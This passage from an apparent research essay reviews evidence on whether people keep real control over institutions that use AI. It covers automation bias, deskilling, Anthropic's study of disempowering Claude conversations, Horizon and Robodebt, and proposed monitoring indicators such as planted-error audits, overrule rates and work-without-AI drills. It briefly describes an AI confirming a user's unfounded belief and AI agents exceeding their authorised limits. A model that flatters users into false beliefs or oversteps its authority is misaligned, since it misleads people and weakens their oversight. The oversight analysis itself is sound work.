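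Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Those with access to AI solved 71% when its advice was right but only 31% when it was wrong. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports similarly that 1,372 people accepted 73% of the faulty answers across all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments.

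Adding reviewers may help an office catch more wrong advice. If each reviewer independently rejected wrong advice 20% of the time, at least one of three would reject it 49% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

Control also includes declining to decide, as when a caseworker sends a doubtful case to a specialist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

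In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later one, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. When the advice appeared on the screen automatically, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose AI system normally answers trivia questions correctly has a good reason to trust it on the next one. The experiments are better evidence that people fail to notice when they are asking an AI system questions it can't answer reliably. Three newer models often answered most of the film questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest one. As models improve,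 their users will meet fewer errors and may have less reason to look for them.

### Explanations, money and accountability

People in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed most of the AI's wrong answers, all of which came with explanations. Nobody received the same answers without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations made things better or worse. Bansal, Wu and colleagues made this comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) and found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

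Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report an exception in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. A planning officer can quickly check the claim that an extension would be half a metre above the legal limit, but not the claim that it would be out of keeping with the area.

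Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people with access to AI, this raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% and the share they got right from 11% to 16%. They also asked for advice slightly less often. But people without AI declined 41% of questions under the same payments. Shaw and Nave likewise found that many people still accepted faulty advice when they were paid for accuracy and got feedback after each puzzle.

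A small payment is a weak substitute for having to justify a decision. The most relevant experiment on accountability is in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

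This result may not hold in an office where officials have to explain themselves when they wrongly overrule the AI but can blame the software when they follow a wrong recommendation. Stricter accountability there would give officials another reason to agree with the AI.

### Doctors working without AI

To replace an AI system, people also need enough skill to do the work themselves. The most direct test comes from colonoscopy, where some doctors use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

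Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

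The mix of patients changed as well. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been examined. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have affected the comparison.

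After AI was introduced, even the examinations that used it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found unaided a few months earlier. This makes a change in patients seem more plausible, because if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter most for cancer, did not change.

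Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while the doctors used it, and after it was removed. They measured skill by the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

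| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in that group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore seems unlikely. However, the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian figure, unlike the Polish one, is not adjusted for differences between patients.

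Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish result would then apply when a hospital's AI fails for an afternoon, and the Norwegian result when the hospital removes it for good. A hospital might therefore be able to give up AI even if its doctors perform worse during a brief failure.

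Some evidence also suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

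### Programmers who never learn the skill

An institution can also lose a skill because its new staff never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

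Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants mostly had it write or repair their code and averaged about 33%. Another twelve asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written and averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or better programmers to begin with. The study also covered only about an hour of learning, so it doesn't show whether the slower learners would have caught up after a month on the job.

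Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to two supervised competitions that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so an employer who looks only at that work could not tell them apart. An employer who tests applicants without AI can still find skilled people, as long as enough of them exist.

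Nobody has measured how AI use affects skills across a whole workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill but cover few people, and that records of AI use, which cover millions, do not measure skills.

### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. Anthropic gives the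 rates of severe cases:

- **Reality distortion**, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that the police are following them.
- **Value judgement distortion**, in about 1 in 2,100. A user might ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept the verdict.
- **Action distortion**, in about 1 in 6,000. A user might let Claude make many personal decisions and write the messages that carry them out.

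An AI model classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rating on a four-level scale. That is fairly good agreement, but severe cases are so rare that a few false positives could inflate the rates. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe reality distortion, about two thirds of the cases it found would be errors.

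In about 1 in 5,500 conversations, the study also found evidence that a user had acted on what Claude told them in a way that conflicted with their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rate could be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore miss the problem or even reward it.

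Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. Several things besides a loss of control could explain the rise.

Users increasingly discussed high-risk topics such as relationships and health, but this explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within those topics. The users may have changed too. More conversations showed signs of user distress, either because more vulnerable people were using Claude and rating it or because people had become more willing to confide in it. The study did not follow individual users, so it cannot separate these explanations.

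Sampling is harder to rule out. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about basic mistakes and 30 have disempowerment potential. A better model then cuts the complaints to 100, and nothing else changes. The 30 conversations now make up 4.3% of the rated conversations instead of 3%. The same thing could happen within each topic, so comparing conversations on the same topic doesn't remove the problem. A random sample of all each month's conversations would remove it, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

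Anthropic also released two new models in May 2025, shortly before the sharpest increase. But the increase continued for several months, which suggests that the release was not the only cause. Potentially disempowering conversations probably became more common among those that users rated, but it is unknown whether they became more common among all conversations.

These conversations are also only indirect evidence about human control within an institution. The rates were highest in conversations about personal relationships and below 1% in software development, which is much closer to office work. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. By that standard, all the nurses in a hospital could count as fully empowered even if nobody there could write a rota without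 the software.

### Horizon and Robodebt

The Horizon and Robodebt scandals show what can happen when people notice that an automated system is wrong but the institution defends it. Neither system was modern AI (Horizon was accounting software, and Robodebt used a simple formula), but they are useful here because the dates of the warnings and of the institutions' responses are well documented.

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Local managers called subpostmasters soon reported that it showed shortfalls they could not explain. Their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls, but they could not see the data needed to trace the errors. Many remember the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem, which made each complaint look isolated. Courts convicted more than 900 people in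 cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In 2003, an independent expert in a civil case concluded that the Horizon system in one branch was defective. The Post Office settled the case and continued to prosecute. In 2013, investigators it had hired reported that defects had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended their work in 2015 and kept defending Horizon until it lost in the High Court in 2019.

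Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost their job, and claimed benefits from January to June. The formula would spread the income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously done much more to check such differences before demanding money. Under the automated scheme, people often had to find old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

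Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averages was inconsistent with the law. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions ruled several times that such debts had no legal basis. The government continued the scheme and did not appeal the rulings. An appeal would have brought the question before a court.

| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings | 2000, from subpostmasters | 2014, from government lawyers |
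| Official recognition | December 2019, when the High Court found that software errors could cause false shortfalls | November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court |
| Repair | Appeal judges overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024 | The government announced refunds of A$721 million in 2020 and agreed to further compensation in 2025 |
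| First warning to recognition | 19 years | 5 years |

In both cases, people without much power could tell that the system was wrong, but they could not make the institution stop using its results. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, they could detect the problem but could not interrupt the action in time. Training the subpostmasters to understand the software better would not have given them the power to interrupt it. Both institutions also had strong reasons to resist. The Post Office would have had to reopen old convictions, and the Australian government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

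Horizon also became hard to replace. The Post Office had been trying to develop a successor, but it was still using Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling.

We cannot tell from these cases how often institutions behave this way, because the cases are famous for how great the harm was and how slow the response. An agency that fixes a faulty system within a week rarely makes the news. Modern AI could make such errors harder to contest, since a language model may give different answers to the same case and nobody can point to a single faulty formula. But an outside expert with access to the model could test it on thousands of invented cases, which the subpostmasters could not do with Horizon.

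### A threshold, a steady decline, or neither

These studies show neither a threshold nor a steady decline in human control. Most of them measured people once or compared two periods, so, like the two counts of Australian deer, they cannot show whether a change was gradual or sudden. The Norwegian study had three phases and found no lasting decline. The monthly figures on Claude conversations are frequent enough to reveal a change of pace and show a sharp rise around June 2025, but the sample could have changed at the same time.

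Horizon and Robodebt fit the sudden-loss account better than the lag hypothesis. The subpostmasters were in a weak position from the day Horizon arrived, because of their contracts and their lack of access to the data. The Australian government removed many human checks when it automated the Robodebt scheme. The harm built up over years in both cases, but much of the loss of control came from decisions made at the start. An observer could have found those decisions in the contracts and the design of the scheme before the first false debt appeared.

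## Indicators that could warn of lost control

Testing people directly would probably give the most useful warnings. An institution could plant errors in an AI system's output to see who catches them, or have staff work without the system for a day. Many proposed indicators instead measure how much AI an institution uses or how often its staff overrule it, and both are poor guides to human control.

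### Five criteria

An indicator is a repeated measurement meant to show whether human control is weakening. The evidence on invasions and on AI suggests five criteria for a good one:

1. It tracks control and not just use, which stayed at 100% in the planning office while control fell.
2. It gives lead time, the time between a warning and the point at which action no longer works. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators among the ways in which people can fail to sense a problem. The number of lawsuits over a faulty system, for example, rises only after the harm.
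3. It has a known detection probability, without which a reassuring result means little.
4. It resists changes in recording effort, so a scandal or a new reporting form doesn't move it.
5. Someone has the authority and money to act on it.

| Indicator | Tracks control? | Lead time | Known detection probability? | Resists changes in recording? | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the economy, culture or lawmaking | Weakly | Possibly years | No | Poorly | Tax or limit AI |
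| Which groups can decide an outcome | Formal authority only | Good if rules change slowly | No | Well | Keep enough people in the group |
| Contracts, budgets and other public records | Mainly dependence | Months or years | No | Poorly | Inspect the institution |
| Overrule rate | Ambiguous | Unclear | No | Poorly | Test the reviewers |
| Planted errors | Yes, for noticing mistakes | Months or years | Yes, for the planted types | Well, if difficulty stays the same | Retrain staff or suspend the system |
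| Drills without AI | Yes, for replacing AI | Months or years | Partly | Well | Hire and train staff |
| Cost and time of replacement | Yes, for replacing AI | Often years | Only after a trial | Fairly well | Renegotiate or switch |
| Statistical signs of a tipping point | In theory | In theory | Very low in short records | Poorly | None in particular |

These ratings are judgements, since no published study appears to have compared the indicators in the same institutions.

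### Measures for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and the state. The economic ones include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. For the state, they suggest measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is an attempt to gather metrics like these in one place.

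Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered. The complexity of legislation has a different problem as an indicator, which is that laws were hard to read long before AI.

The fraction of corporate decisions made mostly by AI comes closest to measuring control, but companies may not know what that fraction is. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment?* The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the software only supported human decisions. In practice, managers often concentrated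 on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to review the answers of low-scoring ones. A survey relying on these employers' own descriptions would have overstated human control.

Figures for a whole society are still needed, because tests in individual offices can't show whether losses in one area are causing losses in another. Every office in a country could pass its tests while the government came to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages would reveal the change, and finance ministries can already calculate it.

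### Who can decide an outcome

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring who has the power to settle a decision. Their report for the research organisation RAND uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can determine the outcome if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would end this power. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

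Take a committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Suppose the committee then replaces some of its members with AI systems that can vote:

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

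On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, replacing one person with an AI reduces the number of possible all-human majorities of three from ten to four. After three replacements, the remaining people can't decide anything without an AI member's vote, and the AI members can decide everything without them. There are always ten possible majorities of three, so an observer who recorded only their number and size would see no change.

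If the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they act as a single member who decides every question. This matches the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. But that condition alone doesn't show that people have lost power, because a committee of five people that requires unanimity also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all five.

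Few committees give AI a vote, so a more immediate concern is what Moon and Boudreaux call *agenda control*, in which AI shapes the options that people see. Suppose that 40 people apply for a job and AI passes three of them to a five-person committee. All ten possible three-person majorities are still human, but they can choose only among those three applicants. The committee can compare only three of the 780 possible pairs of applicants. "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore," Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The committee could test the shortlist by adding a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, without marking them, and recording how often it prefers them to the AI's choices.

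Coalition counts also miss members who have a vote but approve whatever the AI recommends. The counts are therefore best for decisions with written voting rules, where people can use them to work out the effect of a rule change before adopting it. Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Auditing the model alone wouldn't be enough, because the same model could end human control in an office with twenty officers but not in one with forty.

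### Public records

Outsiders can look for signs of lost control in public records, a method called open-source monitoring. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and assessed twelve kinds of evidence. They rated procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor but only moderately valuable for detection.

Such records can reveal dependence early. For example, a contract might leave only the supplier able to read an agency's case files, or a budget might contain no money for training new caseworkers. The records are much less likely to show whether the remaining caseworkers still check the AI's recommendations, so detecting a loss of oversight requires watching the people as well as the AI. Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, the people running them review their work less critically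 and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give up.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has validated their ratings against real incidents, and much of their work concerns AI agents that exceed their authorised limits, which is a different problem from staff who stop checking. Public records are still an inexpensive way to choose which institutions to test first.

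### Why overrule rates mislead

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. An overrule rate is cheap to collect because most software can log it, but a low rate may mean that the AI is usually right or that the reviewers are passive. The expected rate is

r = e × h + (1 − e) × f

- **r** is the share of recommendations that reviewers overrule.
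- **e** is the share that are wrong.
- **h** is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overrule.
- **f** is the share of correct recommendations that they overrule by mistake.

Suppose that one office has careful reviewers and another has passive ones. The first office's AI is wrong in 2% of cases, and its reviewers catch 90% of those errors and wrongly overrule 0.5% of the correct recommendations. The second office's AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers catch only 20% of those errors and wrongly overrule 0.3% of the correct recommendations. Reviewers in both offices overrule about 2.3% of all recommendations, but out of every 1,000, the careful reviewers miss 2 errors and the passive ones miss 80.

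A falling rate can also reflect both better AI and worse reviewing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can weaken oversight because reviewers lose practice. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 50%, 1% of all recommendations will still contain an uncaught error.

People can also overrule AI advice too often. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore reject AI advice just when it would help most. The paper proposes that people commit in advance to following the AI. This could improve decisions where the AI is reliably better than people, but someone would still have to check that it remained better, and reviewers who always defer could not do so.

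*ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) reports ICO advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Review times can help identify them, since an officer who approves a forty-page application in twenty seconds hasn't read it. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the officer may have left the application open without reading it.

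If managers reward a particular overrule rate, reviewers can reach it by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Treating an unusual rate as a reason to test the reviewers is safer. A planted-error test measures h, and a matching set of correct recommendations measures f. The office can then use the formula to estimate how often its AI is wrong.

### Planted errors

Airports already test their staff this way. Software called *threat image projection* inserts pictures of weapons and other banned items into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. A 2018 newsletter from the research organisation CASRA describes a study that used these records to detect a decline within a single shift. When the workload was high, officers' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster.

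An office could test its reviewers similarly. An auditor takes an old case, changes the AI's recommendation to include a known mistake, and puts the case in an officer's queue among real ones. The officer doesn't know which cases are tests, and the auditor withdraws each test case before it affects anyone.

The office needs enough planted cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. A standard formula for comparing two rates is

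n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of planted cases in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that sounds a false alarm 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, then

n ≈ (1.11 + 0.46)² / 0.04 ≈ 62

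Detecting smaller declines takes many more cases. The office would need about 199 in each period to detect a fall to 80%, and 686 to detect a fall to 85%. If the catch rate drops by five percentage points a year, the office would probably detect the decline after four years with 62 cases per period, or after one year with 686. Planting more errors would therefore help the office detect a decline sooner.

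Sixty-two cases are enough to judge the office as a whole but not each officer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results into large samples and using a large library of threats that represents what officers have to find. Auditors should also plant errors where reviewers are least likely to look. In an example from the ICO, a manager studies the candidates the software marks green and only glances at those marked red. Mistakes planted among the green candidates would make that manager look careful, so the auditor needs to put some strong candidates in the red group.

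The tests can change what they measure, because people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common. If an office reviews 3,000 recommendations in six months and 2% are wrong, there are 60 real errors, so 62 planted ones would roughly double the total. The officers would probably catch more of the real errors too, but their results would overstate how many they would catch if the tests stopped.

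A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a more serious objection, that such tests would probably catch many failures but would concentrate on the kinds people expect. The tests would also ignore institutional reasons for failing to act, such as fear of liability or a slow response to faults that staff have correctly identified. In the Horizon case, for example, subpostmasters noticed the false shortfalls, but the Post Office kept prosecuting.

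Offices can catch some unexpected errors by deciding a random sample of cases without the AI and comparing the results. The planning office does this with one case in ten, or 600 a year if it handles 6,000 applications. An unknown type of error that affects one application in 200 would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among those 600, though someone would still have to recognise it.

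Testing an institution's willingness to act is harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) warns that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. An auditor could report a planted fault that affects the whole system and time how long managers take to suspend the system. The drill could reveal that nobody knows who may switch it off. But managers who do well in the drill might still refuse to act when a real fault would expose them to lawsuits, so people outside the institution also need to see the results.

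### Working without AI and replacing it

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Unlike planted errors, a drill can test this directly. Staff work without the AI system for a day or a week, and an auditor records how many cases they finish and how many they get right.

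The results need a baseline from before the AI arrived. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a person's disempowerment as what they could originally have achieved alone, minus what they can expect to achieve while using the AI. Suppose an office used to get 90% of its decisions right, and now gets 85% right with AI and 60% right without it. The AI adds 25 percentage points to what the staff can now do alone, but the office's accuracy is still 5 points lower than it was originally. An office that first measured its unaided work after five years of AI use would see only the 25-point gain.

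A short drill can underestimate staff, who may be slow on the first day and then recover their skills, as the Norwegian study of doctors suggests they might. It can also overestimate them, because an office that copes with a four-day outage by postponing difficult cases couldn't do so for three months. Managers who know the date may also schedule their best people, so the auditor should choose the date and the staff at random.

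An office has to measure separately how long it would take to replace its AI system with another supplier's and with people. The Pentagon took about eight months to replace one company's models with other companies'. An office might be able to change suppliers in a month but need two years to train enough staff to work without AI. Managers' estimates of these times are unreliable until someone has tested a replacement, for example by exporting the records and running 5% of cases on a rival system. A good time for this test is before the contract is due for renewal, when the office can still demand better terms. Rising replacement times may also give more warning than a falling catch rate, because an AI system can become hard to replace while staff are still good at spotting its mistakes.

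Some theories of AI's effects include a tipping point. In a model summarised by MIT, people who receive very accurate AI advice put less effort into learning, and the shared knowledge that depends on their effort has a critical threshold. Critical slowing down might in theory give a warning near such a threshold, but institutions would have far too little data to see it. An office that tests itself twice a year would take thirty years to collect sixty results. With 62 planted cases per test and an 80% catch rate, chance alone would typically move each result by about five percentage points, so the office would do better to look at the catch rate itself.

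### What the law requires

The main American laws on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue over $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

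These laws would probably not reveal a slow loss of control in a planning office or a hospital. The planning office isn't an AI developer, and it may never have an incident. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If planning officers gradually stop reading applications, that doesn't meet the definition. The laws could be more useful at AI laboratories, which are both developers and heavy users of AI. An independent auditor there could plant errors in AI-written research code and count how many the staff catch.

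The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including software that screens job applicants. However, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Even once these duties apply, an organisation could appoint a trained overseer without measuring how many errors that person catches. The Act also lets organisations delete a high-risk system's logs after as little as six months, which is too short to reveal a decline over several years. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that academics and policymakers often confuse oversight with control, which makes it harder to evaluate whether a system is really under human supervision.

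British data protection rules cover what reviewers do more directly. A decision counts as solely automated, and requires extra safeguards, if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection* (2023) tells organisations to record which automated decisions people contest and which ones change as a result. If these records show serious or frequent mistakes, the organisation must fix the cause and, if necessary, suspend the system. This ties action to a measurement, but the measurement depends on people complaining, and many won't know that software made a mistake. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

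Public auditors seem best placed to collect better data, since many can already inspect government offices and don't profit from the AI. Suppliers could provide overrule rates and review times from thousands of customers, but they have a reason to make their products look well supervised. Pooling results across offices would also help detect sudden changes. After a model update, 62 offices that each planted one error could together detect a general fall in the catch rate about as well as one office that planted 62.

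### A trigger for a planning office

Suppose the planning office has cut its staff to twenty and still handles 6,000 applications a year. Before the cut, an outside auditor planted 200 errors, and the officers caught 180, or 90%. The auditor now plants 62 new errors every six months, with the same mix of types and difficulty.

A reasonable trigger would be 49 or fewer errors caught out of 62. If the true catch rate is still 90%, the office would hit this trigger by chance less than 1% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if the rate has fallen to 70%. At 80%, the chance is just under half in any one round but over 70% in at least one of two rounds. The auditor should also run an extra round after any major model update or further staff cut, because a sudden loss of control could happen between the regular tests.

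A second trigger would be based on drills in which staff work without AI. The office receives about 120 applications a week, and changing suppliers takes four weeks. If staff can work at half speed without AI, 240 applications would pile up during the change. With the new system, the office might clear 12 more applications a week than it receives, so the backlog would last another 20 weeks. If that is the longest delay the council will accept, the office should act when a drill shows its staff working at less than half speed.

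The council would agree on the response before the first test:

1. **Within two weeks of a low catch rate:** the auditor plants another 62 errors. Meanwhile, officers decide one case in five without the AI instead of one in ten, and the office makes no further staff cuts.
2. **If the second result is also 49 or lower:** the office stops using AI recommendations for the kinds of application where officers missed the most errors. It can still use the AI to draft letters.
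3. **If a drill shows the office working at less than half speed:** the office hires or retrains officers and doesn't extend the AI to any new work until it passes another drill.
4. **Before restarting the recommendations:** officers have to catch at least 56 of 62 new errors, which is about the original rate.

Where real losses of control are rare, even a good test produces many false alarms. These do little harm, because the first step requires only some extra testing and slower work for a few weeks. The later steps are more expensive, and the head of the office may be tempted to put them off when applications are piling up. The council should therefore give the auditor the power to start the response and set aside money for it in advance. California's emergency funds, for example, allowed divers to start treating the seaweed within 17 days.
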